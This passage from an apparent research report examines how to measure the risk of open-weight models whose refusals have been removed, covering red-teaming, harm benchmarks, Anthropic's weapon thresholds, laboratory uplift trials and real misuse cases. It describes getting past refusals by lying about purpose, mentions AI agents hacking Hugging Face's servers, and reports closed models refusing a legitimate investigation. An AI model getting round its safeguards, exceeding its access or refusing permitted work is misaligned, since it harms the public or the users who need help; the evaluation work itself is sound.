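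Their written rule avoided some of the difficulty. A response to a request about weapons or hacking counted as a success if it gave steps, even if they wouldn't work. A fake news response had to be capable of causing harm. This is a sensible way to test whether an attack got past a model's refusals, but it doesn't show whether instructions for weapons or hacking would work, which a tester of a de-aligned model needs to know.

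Wan and colleagues also collected 1,040 responses from two models whose refusals they had suppressed. Eight automated evaluators classified most of the responses as harmful, but no person labelled them. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 13 used human annotation, and 23 did not define harmfulness.

Like the mathematician who gave a hint, a chemist who notices a wrong step and asks the model to reconsider has supplied knowledge that a beginner wouldn't have. The session then shows what a skilled person can get from the model, and a beginner would probably get less. The same is true of the session in which a professional had GLM-5.3 combine two software flaws. Testers can partly correct for this by recording each time they corrected the model or chose between its suggestions, so readers can see how much of the final answer came from the tester.

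### How refusals distort human ratings of harm

Even careful human ratings can fail to show the quality of harmful answers. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, had 26 professional red-teamers write 726 prompts, half of which included an image. The researchers sent the prompts to four models that accept images and later to their four successors, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People rated the responses 82,256 times, about 16 times per response for the older models and 12 for the newer ones, on a scale from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful).

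A refusal gets a 1 on this scale, and so does a harmless, useful answer. Claude models had the lowest harm scores in both rounds, but they also refused most often. Ford and colleagues conclude that the low scores reflect these refusals and don't show that the answers Claude does give are inherently safer.

The average harm rating can be written as

$$\bar h = r\cdot 1+(1-r)\,h$$

where $r$ is the share of prompts that the model refuses and $h$ is the average rating of its other responses. Suppose that one model refuses 80% of prompts and its other answers average 4, while another refuses 10% and its other answers average about 1.67. Both models have an average rating of 1.6. If somebody removed all their refusals, and the newly released answers were like the ones each model already gave, the average for the first would jump to 4 and the average for the second would stay near 1.67.

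The study tested eight models without removing their refusals, so it gives no direct evidence about models whose refusals have been removed. Raters marked which of the responses they had rated 1 were outright refusals, which suggests an easy improvement: a tester can use these marks to calculate $h$ separately and see how harmful the model is when it answers. Even then, $h$ is only a warning sign, because a model may refuse exactly the requests on which its answers would do the most damage.

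### A benchmark that terrorism specialists wrote and graded

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, has tried to combine specialist judgement with the consistency of a benchmark. Its staff built a fixed set of prompts based on ways terrorists might use AI, sent them to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. They asked for one answer to each prompt and did not follow up or try to get round refusals.

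The models refused outright 57% of the time, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the press release for this pilot. Another 15% of responses were hedged compliance. A labeller that counted these as refusals because of their opening refusals and warnings would have reported a 72% refusal rate. Around a third of all responses, or roughly three quarters of those that weren't full refusals, gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

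Refusals depended heavily on the subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about bladed weapons, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that full refusal rates also varied by model, from almost 90% for some to below 50% for one leading product.

The specialists also varied the user's stated purpose. The models complied 17% of the time when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content of the request was the same. Somebody planning an attack can lie about their purpose, so 42% is the more realistic baseline for judging what removing refusals adds. Going from 42% to nearly 100% slightly more than doubles compliance, whereas a 17% baseline makes the increase look almost sixfold.

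#### The comparison with a web search

To estimate uplift, Tech Against Terrorism used a program to run web searches equivalent to each prompt and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time. Graders then judged what the model's answer added to those results. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond this baseline. Nine gave instructions that the graders considered technically accurate and ready to use.

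This is a more thorough baseline than HarmBench's brief Google searches, and the graders also consider accuracy. But counting models with "at least one" such answer makes the result sensitive to grading mistakes. If graders wrongly credited 1% of answers with beating the search, a model that gave 30 answers on these weapons would have a 26% chance of being counted by mistake, since $1-0.99^{30}\approx 0.26$. Each model's share of answers above the baseline would be easier to interpret.

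#### What 89% and 100% leave out

Two of the 27 models were de-aligned versions that other developers had made and published. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, about 92 each, the true rates could be from about 81% to 94% for the first and 96% or higher for the second. The purpose the user gave can't have affected whether the second model complied, since it complied with every request.

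Neither figure measures how good the help was. The pilot counts a response as compliant if it assists with the request instead of refusing it, so a confident but wrong answer can count as much as a correct one. The model with the lower figure may still be more helpful. To compare the two models, one would need to know how many of their answers beat the search baseline, how many were accurate, and whether a user could tell the good answers from the bad.

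Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts much of this. He argues that tests should measure a model's willingness to help separately from the uplift it provides, because a model that agrees to help and answers badly has a different fault from one that refuses reliably. He also notes that a confident but nonsensical answer provides no uplift.

#### The larger second edition

In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published results for 134 models, 13 of them de-aligned. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports 627 requests, while ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo* describes over 200 requests in three rounds, with a different stated purpose each time. The two accounts are consistent if there were 209 requests, each in three versions.

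A model failed if it gave at least one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. Of the 134 models, 81 failed, including all 13 de-aligned models. Another 51 gave some useful advice without failing, and only two, both from Anthropic, passed.

A user who claimed to be a safety researcher got a usable answer 16.9% of the time, and a self-declared terrorist got one just under 2% of the time. Both rates are far below the pilot's 42% and 17%. The models, the prompts and what counted as help had all changed since the pilot, so the lower rates don't show that models became safer between July and October.

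The score out of 100 measures how consistently a model refuses, weighted by how serious the subject is. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, and a de-aligned version scored about 3, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. In FAR.AI's biology tests, a de-aligned version of this model showed less knowledge than the 70B and 405B Llama models. De-aligned versions of those larger models would also score close to zero, so the score would not distinguish a modest model from a very capable one.

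According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that the benchmark tests only whether a model supplies the requested content, and that a user might still be unable to act on it. Press accounts give a different impression when they count the points in a reply. CBS News reports that a de-aligned Llama listed 18 points in response to one request and 20 in response to another, but anybody planning an attack might think of all 18 unaided. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that 41 models gave at least four answers that a terrorist could use without further information. This figure is more informative because it concerns the content of the answers, though it still depends on the graders' judgement.

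It is unclear how much of the second edition specialists graded themselves. With 627 responses from each of 134 models, there would be about 84,000 to read. Hadley told CBS News that his organisation can do the benchmark for $500, which is less than one cent per response if it covers a whole edition, or about 80 cents if it covers a single model. Neither amount would pay a specialist to check a technical answer, so either the figure leaves out staff time or a program did most of the grading. If a program did, the results also depend on its reliability.

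#### Who benefits from the result

Tech Against Terrorism funded the pilot itself and has an interest in what the results imply. It offers to work with developers to build its list of terrorist uses into their tests, and it wants governments and developers to fund independent benchmarks. Hadley is also chief executive of QuantSpark AI. These interests are a reason to have somebody else grade a sample of the responses, but not to dismiss the measurements. Daniel Byman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University who read the second report, told WIRED that some of the failures were astonishing, but his reaction can't replace a second set of grades.

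Hugging Face, which hosts many de-aligned models, has the opposite interest. Yacine Jernite, who leads its work on machine learning and society, told CBS News that the benchmark is welcome as one signal among many, but that people shouldn't equate "abliterated" with "harmful". He points out that when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face's servers, advanced closed models refused to help investigate because they misclassified the request as an attack. Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models instead. The example is a fair argument against treating every refusal as a benefit, but it doesn't show how much a de-aligned model would help an attacker.

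### What experts concluded about models without safeguards

Developers of closed models can run the most important test here, which is to have specialists use a version with its safeguards off. Anthropic does this for chemical and biological weapons and compares the results with two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones.

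In the system card it released with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but judges that it falls short of CB-2. Anthropic calls the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, it reached the same two judgements for Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty about CB-2.

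A model can give significant uplift without crossing the threshold for new weapons. For example, it can save an expert team months of reading and planning and still be unable to replace the experts. Both verdicts depend on the quality of the model's help, which can't be inferred from its refusal rate, because that rate would be about the same for any model with its refusals off.

Specialists can also identify what a model lacks. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial online summary of Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that one weakness was misjudging how complex an experimental design should be. *Section 2*, from the same set of summaries, reports that two experts in defence against chemical weapons found the model a useful force multiplier but incapable of new insights. A multiple-choice test would not have shown either finding.

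On that assessment's automated tests of long written tasks in virology, several models scored between 0.79 and 1.00, which left little room to distinguish the strongest models. Anthropic therefore also relies on people, and its system card for Mythos Preview lists automated tests, expert red-teaming, and trials in which people use the model.

Much of the result then depends on a few people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* argues that Anthropic based its verdict mostly on the model's failures in red-teaming by experts and non-experts. It adds that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three assessing chemical weapons. Anthropic also has a commercial stake in its conclusions about its own models, although its willingness to call the judgement unclear is somewhat to its credit.

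A verdict of "not crossed" also leaves out much of what the experts learned. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on which bottlenecks the model removes for an attacker. These levels would help people who assess de-aligned models too. A finding such as "it can plan the work but can't diagnose a failed experiment" is more informative than a yes or no, and a later team can check whether it still holds.

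The verdicts on Mythos don't apply directly to open-weight models. Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, so nobody outside the company should be able to make a de-aligned copy. But open-weight models have tended to trail closed ones by less than a year on general measures. If the lag in biology is similar, experts may soon have to make the same judgement about a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. A "much less clear" judgement would then be riskier, because the developer can't withdraw the weights if the experts are wrong.

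### What a search that finds nothing can show

Red-teaming can prove that a model is able to give a certain kind of help, because one good example is enough, but it can't prove that the model is unable to. In the 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues, the crowdworkers made no attacks involving computer code, although the models had trained partly on code. The researchers' own informal testing also found that asking the model to play a malevolent character could work as an attack, and this type was missing from the 38,961 attacks they released. Someone who saw only that dataset might have thought that neither weakness existed.

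The number of testers puts a rough limit on what a failed search can show. Suppose that a share $p$ of all suitable experts could get dangerous help from a model, and that $n$ experts, chosen at random, all fail. The largest value of $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of this happening is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

With three experts, $p_{\max}$ is 63%. With ten it is 26%, and reducing it to 1% takes about 300 experts. Real assessments are less crude, since each expert asks many questions and reports partial successes. But more questions from one person don't replace questions from other people, who bring different knowledge and try different things.

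Testers also don't resemble a random sample. About 80% of the attacks in the 2022 study came from roughly 50 of the workers, and some workers were much better at attacking the model than others. The pay rewarded speed, so some reused a template and changed only the name of the group. Ganguli and colleagues checked that neither the busiest workers nor differences in ability had driven their main results. A company that hires three experts can't make that check. The people who know most about a weapon may also have security obligations that stop them from taking part or from writing down what they found.

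Using several graders helps with one part of the problem. If each grader makes independent errors of typical size $\sigma$, and all share a bias $b$, then the average of $n$ grades has an expected squared error of

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

On a five-point scale with $\sigma=1$ and $b=0.5$, moving from one grader to twelve cuts the typical error from about 1.1 points to 0.6. Adding more graders can never bring it below 0.5. If all twelve don't know enough chemistry to spot a fatal mistake, they will all overrate the answer, and their close agreement will make the rating look reliable.

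A more promising approach is to have specialists decide in advance what a good answer to each request must contain. Scale AI does something like this in FORTRESS, a safety benchmark in which a panel of language models grades answers using a separate marking scheme for each prompt. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a planned benchmark on conversations about violent radicalisation. Experts helped to write its marking scheme, and the organisers will compare human and AI judges with expert ratings. A written scheme also lets a second team check whether it would reach the same grades.

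Fixed prompts make the questions repeatable as well. Ford and colleagues could compare models from different generations because they kept all 726 prompts unchanged. But fixed prompts leave out the follow-up questions that distinguish red-teaming from a benchmark. Replaying an old conversation doesn't restore them, because the tester was responding to the first model's answers and the next model may answer differently. The two Anthropic models that passed Tech Against Terrorism's fixed test in October suggest that such a test can miss harmful answers, since a month later government investigators reported getting viable attack plans from Claude. However, the investigators may have used a different version of Claude and a looser standard for "viable". Even so, a sensible test would use a fixed set to compare models and then give specialists time to question each one freely.

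Publication is a harder problem. Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that organisations have strong incentives not to share red-teaming results because they can be embarrassing or sensitive, and expected this to get worse as models improved. The best evidence that a de-aligned model is dangerous is a correct and complete harmful answer, which nobody should publish. A developer can still publish the number and background of its experts, the hours they spent, the marking scheme, how far the graders agreed and the kinds of mistakes the model made. It could also let a government body read the full transcripts under security restrictions.

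Expert testers bring their own knowledge into the conversation. To avoid this, someone without specialist training could question the de-aligned model, following up as an ordinary user would, and a specialist who took no part in the conversation could grade the transcript afterwards. The grade would then reflect what a beginner can get out of the model, including the errors that a beginner fails to notice. To measure uplift, a tester would only need to add a second group of beginners who attempt the same task without the model.

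## Trials with people and reports of real misuse

An uplift trial compares how well two groups of people do the same task, one group with a model and one without. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so the groups should be similar in skill, patience and anything else that affects the result. If a share $s_1$ of the people with the model succeed, and a share $s_0$ of those without it, the uplift is the difference $s_1-s_0$ or the ratio $s_1/s_0$.

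Scoring a model's text can't measure this uplift, because the text is the same whether its reader understands it, misreads it or already knew what it says. In the primes example, a trial would count how many students hand in a valid proof. The uplift could be negative if students copied a false proof from the model when they would otherwise have found a correct one in a textbook.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

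Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone, while the other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

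The tasks simulated the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and chose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

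Participants used closed models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, without safety classifiers, the separate filters that companies use to block dangerous biology questions. Switching these off doesn't remove the refusals trained into a model, so the models were not necessarily de-aligned. Refusals probably mattered little, though, because the tasks were ordinary laboratory work.

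### Four completions against five

If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher success rate. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have done anything from cutting the rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The trial was too small because the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

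$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,\big[s_0(1-s_0)+s_1(1-s_1)\big]}{(s_1-s_0)^2}$$

Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, for which the formula gives an $n$ of about 72, close to the 75 they planned for. But if the true rate without models is 6.6% and models double the odds of success, the rate with models would be about 12.3%, and the formula gives about 440 people per group. They calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

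The result is evidence against a large effect. Of the 77 people who had access to models, 4 succeeded, which gives a 95% interval for the success rate of about 2% to 13%. That is far below the 27% that a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted. In its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, likewise expresses some confidence that there was no large effect.

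The trial rules out less in relative terms. The forecasters had predicted 12% without models and 27% with them, a ratio of 2.25, which is within the trial's interval. Few novices could do this work in eight weeks with or without a model, but the trial doesn't rule out that a model doubles the number who can.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

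Participants with models also made more partial progress. They succeeded in growing cells more often (68.8%, against 55.3% without models) and about six days sooner, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 22 comparisons are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four.

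### Other trials and their designs

Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier, smaller laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work to make bacteria produce a small protein. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on tasks done at a computer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with specialists.

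| Trial | People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core sequence with models, 6.6% without |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Three days of laboratory work | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology questions and coding problems, up to 13 hours each | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
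| Anthropic | 33 biologists with doctorate-level training | Written plans | Average score of 0.64 with models, 0.37 without |

The written trials found large effects, but the laboratory trials did not. This is partly because a participant can answer a multiple-choice question by copying the model's answer, so such a trial is something like a benchmark of the model itself. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the models alone often did better on those questions than the novices using them.

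The ratio of 4.16 is relative to a low baseline. According to *Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter article critical of the trial, accuracy was about 5% without models and 17% with them, so novices with models still got most answers wrong. The design is also weaker than a fully randomised one, because Zhang and colleagues assigned 47 of the participants at random but had the other ten alternate between working with and without models in a fixed order. Still, the lower end of the 95% interval for the ratio is 2.63, and novices with models beat the experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also attempted.

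Anthropic's result may matter more for serious misuse, because specialists know what to ask and can notice bad advice. But even the best plans in that trial were not fully viable, and nobody had to carry them out.

Safeguards varied between trials, which makes some results hard to apply to a de-aligned model. In two trials from 2024, people wrote plans for biological attacks. OpenAI gave some of its 100 participants only internet access and the rest both internet access and a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. The research organisation RAND used models whose refusals hindered participants. Neither trial found a significant effect. RAND's result could reflect the refusals as well as the models' abilities, so it is weaker evidence of what the same models could do without them. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, however, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting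 sensitive information despite the safeguards, so removing the refusals would probably have changed that result very little.

A trial of de-aligned models would need three groups: one with the internet alone, one with the original model and one with the de-aligned copy. The third group's lead over the first would be the total uplift, and its lead over the second would be the part due to removing refusals. Neither laboratory trial used this design.

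The group without models may also be the wrong baseline by now. Uplift studies measure the effect of AI "relative to a status quo", according to the abstract of a RAND-led paper posted by Signature Science (2026), a company that designs such tests. The status quo now includes thousands of de-aligned models. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared two Claude models directly. It randomly assigned people to one of the models and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The task was harmless and the result is preliminary, but the same design could show how much a newly published model adds to the ones people can already download.

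### High scores and a null result

In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as one of the trial's organisers recalls in a post for METR (2026). A few months later, novices who could use o3 and similar models completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices who couldn't.

One explanation is that scores on text benchmarks overstate how much a model helps its user. Hong and colleagues note that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Much laboratory skill is also tacit, learned by watching and doing. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became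 more convinced that models would have helped.

The other explanation is that the trial tested inexperienced users with models that developers soon replaced. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR, and 40% of the participants with access to a model never uploaded a photograph of their work.

A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks helps to distinguish between these explanations. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio of the DNA assembly task. This was the only one of the 22 steps that the group with models was behind on finishing. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which a good model should be able to help with.

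The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the practical stage was about 41% (12 of 29). With the original count, the rate was only 21% (12 of 56), which made poor laboratory skills look like the main obstacle.

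If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task instead of 12. That figure is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. It also isn't an estimate of uplift, which would require the same calculation for the people without models. But it suggests that wrong answers caused a good part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

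This partly supports both explanations. The benchmark scores overstated how good the models' advice to novices was, and better models may well produce a different result. SecureBio has some stake in the question because it helped write the virology benchmark on which o3 did so well, but other researchers could check the notebooks its recount is based on.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio also doubt that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The success rates for growing cells give this some support. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices working without models managed it.

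In other respects the trial was easier than real misuse. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials. Some tasks were simplified, and nobody had to combine the steps into one project. The METR post concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect in the real world. Even a clear uplift in a trial would not translate directly into harm. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

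The biggest problem with applying this result to de-aligned models is its age. Open-weight models trail closed ones closely, so the best open-weight models of late 2026 are probably more capable than the closed models that Hong and colleagues tested. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models.

Trials are also slow. This one took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The METR post proposes running one about every six months, with the caveat that this works only if a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that. Running trials on leading closed models with all their safeguards off would be a reasonable substitute, and would give some months' warning of what de-aligned models are likely to offer.

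### Plots and attacks that involved AI

Reports of real misuse cover the last step, where somebody acts on a model's help. Tech Against Terrorism tracks such incidents. By July 2026 it had listed over 30 publicly known cases of terrorism, mass violence or violent extremism where somebody had used AI as an "operational assistant", according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

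GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes three cases from 2025. In Las Vegas, a person died in an explosion they had planned with the help of AI. In Pirkkala, Finland, a 16-year-old used AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for a stabbing at his school. In New York, a person arrested for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks claimed to have "used AI" to help make it. GNET says it is difficult to determine what difference AI made in any of these cases.

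AI therefore didn't necessarily cause the 70 deaths linked to it. Experts quoted in the news report *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* note that a would-be terrorist can fairly easily find bomb-making information elsewhere on the internet. Some attackers will also have used a chatbot simply because many people do. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT, about double the share in 2023. Small Wars Journal reports a notable rise during 2025 in plotters using freely available AI products, and wider use alone would probably account for some of that rise.

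However, checking only whether the model supplied a missing fact could understate its effect. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism argues in CTC Sentinel (2026) that many small nudges can add up over a long conversation, for example when a model eases a person's hesitation or treats a violent plan as serious. This is plausible, but counting cases can't confirm it, because nobody knows what the same person would have done without the conversation.

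The number of undetected cases is also unknown. Hadley calls arrests and prosecutions a lagging indicator, because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to charges. Cases involving de-aligned models are probably the hardest to detect, because a model run on someone's own computer leaves evidence only there.

An invented example shows how far this could distort the count. Suppose 100 plotters use AI, 20 with a de-aligned model on their own computers and 80 with an ordinary chatbot. If investigators notice the AI in 10% of the first group's cases and 50% of the second's, a tracker will record 2 cases with de-aligned models and 40 with ordinary ones. De-aligned models would then account for about 5% of recorded cases but 20% of real ones.

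The reports that do mention de-aligned models are mostly claims by users. In the NPR report on WXXI News, the Counter Extremism Project describes somebody in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. The AI security company Alice found a user of a cybercrime forum asking how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommending a tool that removes refusals. These posts show that people with criminal aims know about de-aligned models, but not that anybody got correct answers or committed a crime with them.

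It is disputed whether such people will choose de-aligned models in large numbers. Hadley discusses an article by Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, who argue that AI does more to make terrorists efficient than to transform what they do, and that terrorists have preferred tools that are cheap, accessible and simple. He accepts most of this but replies that a de-aligned model on private hardware has these qualities and is also hard to detect. That is a good reason to expect some use, but an ordinary chatbot is simpler still. In the pilot of Tech Against Terrorism's own benchmark, ordinary models often helped a user who claimed to be doing research, so many plotters may never need an altered one.

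The tracker would be more informative about de-aligned models if each entry recorded which model the person used, whether somebody had altered it, and what the person asked. Investigators who seize a computer with a de-aligned model on it could learn more than they can from most evidence of this kind, because they would have the exact copy. A specialist could put the same questions to that copy, the original model and a search engine to see whether removing the refusals had changed the answers.
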